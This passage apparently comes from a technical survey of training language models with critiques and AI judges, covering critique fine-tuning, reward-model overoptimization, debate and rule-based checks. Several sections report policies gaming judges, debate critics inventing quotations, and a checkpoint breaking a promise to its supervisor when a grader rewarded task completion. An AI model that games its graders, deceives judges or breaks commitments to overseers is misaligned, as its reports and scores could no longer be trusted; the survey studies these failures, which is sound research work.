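| 1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| 7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| 14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Critiques did better at every model size, though the gain was small except at 7 billion parameters. No stronger model wrote the text, but the known answers determined which critiques to keep, so the training still relied on outside information.

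A critique of a wrong answer also has to work out the right one to pass the filter, so it may teach the model in much the same way as a worked solution does. The critics of the single wind-speed problem were also told to provide the correct solution whenever they found an error. In both cases, it is hard to separate learning to critique from learning to solve.

Wang, Song and colleagues also tested critiques from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.6% before training, 59.2% after imitating R1's solutions and 60.2% after learning from R1's critiques. Training the model on its own critiques also gave 60.2%. With R1, which wrote out long reasoning, critiques were only slightly better training data than solutions, a much smaller difference than with GPT-4o. Training on the original CFT data lowered the model's score to 44.8%. The researchers attribute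 this drop to the short style of those critiques, which didn't suit a model trained to reason at length.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also removes the filter. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent tries to fix a bug in a software project, then writes an account of which decisions helped or hurt. The researchers train it only on that account, then repeat the process with new attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent's success rate rose from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates. It reached the same score when it wrote its accounts without knowing whether the attempt had passed the final tests.

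This is stronger evidence against the distillation objection, since the agent had neither a teacher nor a filter based on known answers. But it could still learn from the results of running the code, including its own tests. A model that only reads a mathematics problem has no such source of new information.

### Using critiques after training

If CFT taught a model to check answers reliably, the model should also be able to correct its own. Wang, Yue and Chen tested this by having their Qwen2.5-Math model critique each of its solutions and try again if it found an error. With the same sampling settings, its accuracy on MATH fell from 78.8% to 77.9%, or to 77.2% when it wrote the solution and the critique in one go. The model approved some wrong solutions and rejected some right ones, so reliable self-checking does not explain why its direct answers improved.

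*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly trains a model to check its own answers. The 1,730 training examples combine ordinary solutions with critiques and, where the first answer was wrong, a refinement. The researchers tell the teacher models whether each answer is correct before the models critique it, and discard refinements that are still wrong. After training, the model critiques and revises its own answer until it approves the result or reaches a limit.

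A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.9% on five tests with this method. It scored 51.1% before training, and 53.9% after training on the same questions with ordinary solutions. Most of the gain on AIME 2024 came from critiquing while answering. The model scored 57.3% when it answered directly, almost the same as the 57.1% after training on ordinary solutions, and 66.4% with up to three rounds of critique. Those rounds raised its average output length from about 13,500 tokens to 24,900.

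Direct answering improved more clearly in other comparisons. On GPQA, the model trained to critique scored 33.3% without writing a critique, compared with 24.2% after training on ordinary solutions. For a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the scores were 77.7% and 74.6%. Practice at critiquing therefore seems to help direct answers in some cases, but Double-Checker mainly supports keeping the critique step that CFT removes.

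The training data also needed ordinary solutions. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 61.9% to 52.8%. Xu and colleagues believe that a model trained only on critiques and refinements loses some of its ability to answer directly.

### The missing comparison with reward models and critics

Wang, Yue and Chen present CFT as different from reward models and critics, but their main experiment compares it with imitation. These models learned more from GPT-4o's critiques than from its answers. The experiment doesn't show what the same models would have learned from GPT-4o's scores, or from revising their answers after reading its critiques.

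The researchers compare CFT with reinforcement learning, but only with a verifiable reward. Across five mathematics tests, the Qwen2.5-Math model trained with CFT averaged 50.2%. SimpleRL, a project that trained the same base model with reinforcement learning after some supervised fine-tuning, reached 50.9%. CFT took 8 GPU hours and SimpleRL took 1,152, although the CFT figure doesn't include generating 50,000 critiques with GPT-4o. In the one-problem experiment, reinforcement learning scored 40.2% and took over 120 GPU hours, while training on critiques scored 42.2% and took 5. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with GRPO solved 48.0% of problems after 40 updates, six problems fewer than the agent that learned from its own accounts, which solved 49.2%.

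These results suggest that learning from critiques can match a rule-based reward with less training compute, but they don't cover tasks that need a learned judge. The closest test of such a judge is the dataset of answers that GPT-4o approved, which uses GPT-4o's verdicts but not its explanations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.4% after training on this dataset, compared with 57.1% after training on the full critiques. But the approved answers came from WebInstruct, not the policy, and training never penalised the rejected ones. GRPO with a learned judge would score the policy's own answers and make the bad ones less likely.

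The closest comparison for critics is *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025). It trains a model to write a corrected answer after reading a critique, and reports scores up to 15.0 points higher than CFT's on AMC 2023.

A fair test would use the same starting policy, questions, evaluator and total compute for each method. The evaluator's output would serve as a reward in one, as advice for revising answers in another, and as the text the policy learns to write in the third. The test would also have to run long enough for the policy to change, because a judge can keep scoring new answers as the policy improves, whereas CFT's 50,000 critiques describe a fixed set of old answers.

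## Does a more accurate judge produce a better policy?

A policy learns from the scores a judge gives its answers. If the judge overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common, and the judge then scores more answers incorrectly. Benchmarks such as RewardBench can't measure this effect because they test judges on a fixed set of answers.

### When the score rises and quality falls

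Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a gold-standard judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and checked with the gold-standard judge whether the policies had really improved.

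The score used in training kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold-standard score follows the formula

R(d) = d (α − β ln d), where d = √KL

R is the gain over the starting policy. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. The constant α describes how quickly the gold-standard score rises, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as the policy moves further away.

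The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, it reaches 1.79 at d = 4.5, then falls to 0.79 by d = 10. By d = 13 the policy is worse than it was before training. The formula fits poorly at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had about the same α but a smaller β. If β falls from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example, the peak moves from d = 4.5 to d = 6.4 and the gain at the peak rises from 1.79 to 2.24. A larger reward model therefore mainly let the policy train for longer before its answers got worse.

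More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold-standard score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons resisted overoptimization equally well, whatever their size. These results suggest that more accurate judges produce better policies.

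A KL penalty did not prevent overoptimization. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold-standard score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping training early. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences.

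Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the largest KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is smaller than the data term, the policy could gain from a larger KL. Otherwise, a larger KL can't raise the limit and risks overoptimization.

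Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Reinforcement learning can produce new kinds of answers, on which the reward model may do worse.

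### An accurate judge can teach slowly

How quickly a policy learns also depends on how far apart the judge's scores are. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a judge gives them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. The ranking is correct, but the best answer scores only 0.01 above the average, so each update barely raises its probability.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy improves slowly when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of a judge's scores across the answers that the policy is likely to write. The time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that a judge that ranks every pair of answers correctly can improve the policy more slowly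 than one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate judge gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. This second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable value for every possible answer.

Razin and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. To create an accurate judge with low variance, they kept ArmoRM's ranking of the answers but moved its scores closer together. This judge ranked every pair correctly and had a reward variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a less accurate reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores.

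After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on answers from an existing dataset at −0.51. The second correlation is negative partly because the artificial judge had perfect accuracy but very low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

These results apply mainly to short training runs. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under ArmoRM, and it could fall. The main experiments also used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. Dividing should make a narrow range of scores less of a problem, but it also magnifies any noise in those scores.

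The best judge also depended on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no single reward model produced the highest true reward for all of them. The one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4%, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Its own score rose more during training than the other models' scores did, but the policies trained with it did not reach the highest true rewards. A benchmark that ranks judges without considering the policy therefore omits part of what determines how well they work for training.

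### Reasoning judges and a misled gold standard

Judges that reason before scoring tend to do better on benchmarks, but they don't always produce better policies. Think-RM, for example, was more accurate than judges that gave short explanations, but the policies trained with it were no better.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in much longer training runs. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which rated answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, which mostly reduced badly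 formatted outputs.

The researchers used these judges to train three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. Throughout each run, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and generally led to a higher peak before it, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

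With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising instead, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the scores still declined, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of that size.

The judges' accuracy did not predict these results. The table shows how closely the larger judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a separate test, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

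| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning without distillation, 4B | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning without distillation, 8B | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, but policies trained with it scored much higher when gpt-oss-120b graded them. Giving the non-reasoning judge rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request raised its agreement above that of either reasoning judge, but the policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking. Policies also ended up reward hacking when their reasoning judges were trained with GRPO alone, without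 distillation.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at three levels of effort, with judgments averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose with effort, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3. The policy trained with the lowest-effort judge showed the worst reward hacking, and the policy trained with the highest-effort judge received the highest gold-standard scores.

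The answers themselves did not support these scores, which would suggest that reasoning judges produce better policies. The researchers read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently used a strategy that misled the judges instead of doing what the user had asked. Changing the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this strategy did not stop it from working.

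The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the policy's answers with those of a Google model on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, above the 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%, well below Gemini 2.5's 55.9%. The policies that started from Qwen models did worse on the benchmark.

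The reasoning judges therefore did not clearly improve the policy's answers. By imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, they may also have acquired some of its weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses would then score highly with both the reasoning judge and gpt-oss-120b. This would explain why distillation mattered so much. GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, so the strategy's success with it doesn't show whether judges from other developers share these weaknesses. The experiment also shows a limit of using any model as the gold standard, including the reward model that Gao and colleagues used. The model's score is informative only while it can judge the kind of answers the policy gives.

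The policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs also learned to mislead the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where it almost matched OpenAI's o3. Comparing answers in pairs made training take about six times as long on the same hardware.

### Tests against known answers

Mathematics allows a firmer test because a program can check the final answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems. The eight judges came from three model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution without seeing the correct answer. It did not reason before judging, and the reward came from the probability it gave to "Yes, the answer is correct".

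None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised average accuracy on 200 test problems by more than four percentage points at any stage. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell to 9%. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the most accurate of the eight, left accuracy about the same. It accepted one solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

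To check whether the training method was at fault, Wang replaced the judge with a program that checked the answers. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy did not clearly improve with the program either, so its lack of progress is weaker evidence against the judges.

More accurate judges did reduce the damage. Wang measured this as

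h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start of training and F is the share it accepts later. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, h is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Late in training, h was about 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.97 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Across the 12 combinations, h had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. But accuracy did not explain everything. A Qwen judge and a Llama judge that were almost equally accurate on the smaller policy's answers ended with h at 0.82 and 0.67.

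Wang also asked whether reward hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead was exploited sooner. In the clearer case, the policy reached h = 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other pair. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the policies, whereas a company training its strongest model may have only weaker judges available.

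### Debate with a weaker judge

One way to help a weaker judge is to have a strong model point out errors to it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen during training. The tasks were difficult competition-style mathematics problems, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

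The policy plays two roles in the debate: a generator that solves a problem and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. The judge reads both texts and decides eight times whether the solution's final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training updates the same model for both roles.

Without the critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with a verifiable reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the verifiable reward. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training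 continued. This matters more than the higher peak because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on tasks without known answers.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner, but a critique still helped. Letting the generator reply to the critique helped further, bringing accuracy close to that of the standard judge with only a critique. The reply brought no benefit with the standard judge.

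However, the method needs careful balancing. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. Even with a limit, a critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious criticisms. They suspect the results differed partly because the policy in the Wells experiment could already solve most of the problems.

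Another test suggests that the judge limits what a critic can achieve. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when trained directly to label them correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict. Debate also took longer to train, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. It is still unknown whether the approach works for essays or advice, where persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to refute than in mathematics.

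### A rule beside the judge

Another remedy is to combine the judge with a rule-based check that persuasive wording can't affect. Alibaba's Qwen team did this for *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action, such as what a terminal will display after a command. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average is multiplied by five to give a reward of up to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks specific facts and returns either 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's reward with the program's in a ratio of nine to one.

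Despite the rubric, the policy learned to raise its score by praising its own work in its predictions and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. The team countered this in three ways. Part of the reward came from the program's checks, which praise could not affect. The judge's instructions required an exact match wherever the right output was fully determined, so praise there earned nothing. The system gave the judge only the predicted output, without the policy's reasoning.

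The team also tried two other rewards that used only a judge. In the first, the judge compared predictions from the current policy and its initial version with the real output and picked the closer one. Training progressed slowly because the reward was always 0 or 1, and the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible. In the second, the judge assessed whether an output could have come from a real environment. Training barely progressed because the judge rejected too many good predictions. Training with the combined rubric and rule was stable, but most of the reward still came from a judge that a policy might find new ways to exploit.

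### Learning to side with the grader

Even a judge that makes no mistakes in training might not produce the intended policy. A model can learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the judge rewards and do that. The two behave identically as long as the judge rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking, as distinct from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by repeating one trick that scores well, without reasoning about the grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

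To measure reward-seeking, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer another. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, they are following the grader's preference over the developers'.

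The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, whether the alternative was users, developers or a fictional European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds that the increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

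The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and developers who want honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

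To check their method, the researchers tested models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The method therefore detects the tendency in models expected to have it. However, the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from coding tasks.

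A more accurate judge gives a policy fewer mistakes to exploit, but the policy can still learn to seek reward. If the judge always rewards honesty, for example, an honest policy and a reward-seeking one get the same score in training. They would behave differently only when the reward-seeking policy predicted that nobody was grading it, or that the grader would reward something else.

### What would settle the question

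The most direct test would be for people to compare policies trained with matched judges. Gao, Razin, Liu and their colleagues all used a model to represent the true reward instead, and Liu and colleagues' results show that this can fail badly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares generative judges by the policies they train and ranks those policies separately for each evaluator. This reduces dependence on a single evaluator, but it can't rule out weaknesses that the evaluators share.

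A matched experiment would train all the judges on the same human labels, not on labels from a model that later evaluates the policies. Two judges would be equally accurate on the starting policy's answers, but only one would reason before scoring. Another two would use the same scoring method as each other but differ in accuracy. Each judge would then train a copy of the same policy on the same prompts, and raters would compare the answers without knowing which judge trained which policy.

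The raters would need to compare the policies at several stages, because a judge that produces faster gains at first may lead to a worse policy later. The runs would also need to be long, because the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment took at least 700 steps to start improving quickly. With 1,000 independent comparisons between two policies, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% would be clearly above an even split.

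Raters can also make mistakes, and a policy that has learned to mislead judges may mislead hurried people too. The raters would therefore need search engines, time to check facts, and detailed guidelines like those that made Skywork's human labels more useful. Some requests should have answers a program can check, so the researchers can tell whether the raters are rewarding correct answers or merely persuasive ones.

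## Does written feedback teach the policy more than a score?

A critique can state that 17 × 4 is 68, while a policy given only a score has to find this by sampling. Critiques help a model revise an answer when it can read them, but most users want a good first answer and have no critic. For training, critiques are therefore better than scores alone if the policy that learned with them later gives better answers without them than a policy that learned only from scores.

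### When every answer is wrong

When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO gets no signal. Suppose the policy gets 17 × 24 wrong four times, reads a critique of one answer and revises that answer to 408. If the revision is added to the group, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.2. Subtracting the mean gives the revision an advantage of +0.8 and each wrong answer −0.2. The policy can then learn from a correct answer that it rarely or never finds by itself.

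Learning is also slow when successes are merely rare. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for a simple form of reinforcement learning in which wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. If the policy succeeds with probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update from one answer is at most √ε. Averaging over N answers improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so it takes on the order of 1/ε answers just to find the right direction for the update. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 answers.

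In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether critiques can help models correct such failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics problems until accuracy stopped rising. Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29% of the problems, and Qwen3-8B on 4%. The models then revised their failed answers using one of three kinds of feedback: a statement that the answer was incorrect, that statement plus the correct final answer, or a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 2.1% of the answers with the statement alone, 2.0% with the correct answer added and 36.5% with the critique. Qwen3-8B corrected 3.3%, 3.7% and 10.6%, respectively.

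The last figure for each model covers only the wrong answers for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique, about 60% and 50% of them. Counting the rest as failures lowers the repaired shares to 21.9% and 5.3%, so the advantage remains large for the weaker model but is small for the stronger one. GPT-4o also saw the correct answer while writing its critiques, and one published critique lays out a solution method and ends with the correct result, 7/25. Such critiques may have helped by giving the models a plan for reaching the answer, since the final number alone barely helped them.

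### Learning from a revision

An early way to use critiques in training was to turn them into rewards. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), Cao and colleagues had a language model pick out the passages that made an answer better or worse, and gave the policy a separate reward for each. Like scores for reasoning steps, these rewards can show where an error is but not how to correct it.

Critique-GRPO instead trains the policy on the revision as if the policy had written it without help. For each question, the policy writes seven answers, receives a critique of each and revises them all. The algorithm keeps one revision, choosing a correct one if there is any, and adds it to the seven answers. A rule computes the rewards, and each of the eight texts gets the advantage

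advantage = reward − mean reward of all eight

The update changes the probability of the revision given the question alone. That probability can be low, since the policy wrote the revision after reading a critique. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the usual probability ratio for each token with

f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

where p is the probability the policy gives the token without the critique. The strength of the update on the token's log-probability is then proportional to 0.1p / (p + 0.1)². For a token with a probability of 0.9 this is 0.09, and for one with a probability of 0.1 it is 0.25. If the policy gives "68" a probability of 0.1, the update pushes that token almost three times as hard as one the policy already expects.

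The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The models answered without critiques. The score-only method is Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that, like Critique-GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect", then a revision | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect" and the correct answer, then a revision | 45.3 | 66.3 |
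| GPT-4o's critique, then a revision | 47.1 | 68.3 |

More than 40% of the gain over the score-only method came from telling the policy that it was wrong and letting it try again. That message contains no more information than a reward of 0. The explanations added another 2.5 and 2.2 points. Without the token weighting, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.0% with GPT-4o's critiques, only 1.3 points above the score-only method.

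Two very small tests, AMC 2023 and AIME, also contribute a lot to these averages. On AMC 2023, Qwen2.5-7B went from 40.0% to 62.5%, a difference of nine problems. Without these two tests, the gain from critiques falls from 4.4 points to 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.8 to 1.7 for Qwen3-8B.

Zhang and colleagues also let Qwen3-8B write its own critiques. It averaged 68.1% when it could see the correct answers while critiquing, almost the same as with GPT-4o as the critic, and 66.1% when it couldn't. So access to the correct answers mattered more than the strength of the critic. Even the 66.1%, reached without any outside supervision, was higher than the average from training on scores alone.

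*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, the conference version, reports in its abstract average gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points for Qwen models and 7.3 for a small Llama model. The Qwen figures match the gains over the untrained models. For Qwen2.5-7B, score-only training produced 10.6 of the 15.0 points.

### Self-distillation and feedback prediction

Song and colleagues propose two other ways to carry a critique's information over to the first attempt. Let x be the question, y₀ the first answer, c the critique and y₁ the revision. Their self-distillation method updates the policy in the direction

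(R(y₁) − b) ∇ log π(y₁ | x)

where R is the reward, b is the average reward of the first answers and π(y₁ | x) is the probability of the revision given only the question.

The choice of baseline b matters because good critiques can make every revision correct. Suppose one of four first answers is correct and all four revisions are. If b is the mean reward of the revisions, each revision has an advantage of 0 and the policy learns nothing. If b is the mean reward of the first answers, each revision has an advantage of 0.75, which falls to 0 only once the policy answers correctly without the critique.

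The policy wrote y₁ after reading the critique, and strictly the update should correct for this with the factor π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, c). This ratio is a product over all the tokens in y₁. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Such ratios vary greatly between revisions, and training became unstable when Song and colleagues included them, so they leave the correction out and accept some bias.

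The other method, feedback prediction, trains the policy to write the critique itself. The objective is

expected reward over both attempts + λ log π(c | x, y₀)

where λ sets the weight of the prediction. The second term is the objective of critique fine-tuning, but it applies to fresh answers by the current policy and runs alongside reinforcement learning.

The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The table gives the percentage of first attempts, made without a critique, that were correct. "GRPO, two attempts" also showed the policy critiques and rewarded its revisions, but used neither new method. In the puzzles, the policy must work out who is lying (Knights and Knaves), how far each cell in a grid is from the nearest 0 (Binary Matrix), or how to cross a grid with obstacles (Shortest Path). The two MATH-500 rows are for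 policies trained on different problems.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

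Both methods beat GRPO in every row, by a wide margin on the puzzles and by 2 to 8 points on mathematics. Reading critiques during training was enough to improve first attempts on Binary Matrix, but not on the other two puzzles. On Shortest Path, single-attempt GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" to every puzzle. A critique could break this pattern by pointing out an open move.

Song and colleagues tested whether the explanations mattered by replacing each critique with a sentence marking the answer only as correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did worse on both MATH-500 and Knights and Knaves, which is good evidence that the model learned more from the full critiques than from correctness labels alone.

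The experiment can't show whether the text taught the policy to reason or passed on a stronger model's solutions. The critic was about 30 times larger than the policy. Its instructions contained no reference answer, but it could often solve the problem itself. In one published example it lists every cell on the correct route, and in another it corrects the sum to 56,841, the answer to the question. A third critique, of a Knights and Knaves answer, only identifies circular reasoning and suggests what to check. Training the policy on the critic's own solutions would have shown how much of the gain was ordinary distillation.

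The methods also raised scores for creative writing. On WritingBench, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, self-distillation scored 6.7 out of 10 and single-attempt GRPO scored 5.9. These scores are weaker evidence, because policies can learn to get higher scores from a judge model without writing better.

### Learning from a weaker critic

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a critic smaller than the policy to avoid relying on a stronger model. They argue that a weak model can suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case, even if it can't solve the problem or judge the answer reliably.

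In on-policy critique distillation, the policy writes eight answers to each question, the weak critic comments on each, and the policy revises its answers. The method keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness. The rubric is needed because a revision can be correct even when the critique is vague or irrelevant.

The revision's only role is in the filter. The policy instead learns from a frozen copy of itself that has read the critique. Both go through the original answer y token by token, and training reduces the difference between their predictions:

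loss = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_frozen(· | x, c, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the answer before token t. Suppose the answer has reached "17 × 4 =". The policy gives "58" a probability of 0.6, "68" a probability of 0.3 and all other tokens a total of 0.1. With "check the second product" in its context, the frozen copy gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The loss at this token is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7), about 0.40, and reducing it makes the policy more likely to write "68". A score for the whole answer can't provide a target for each token.

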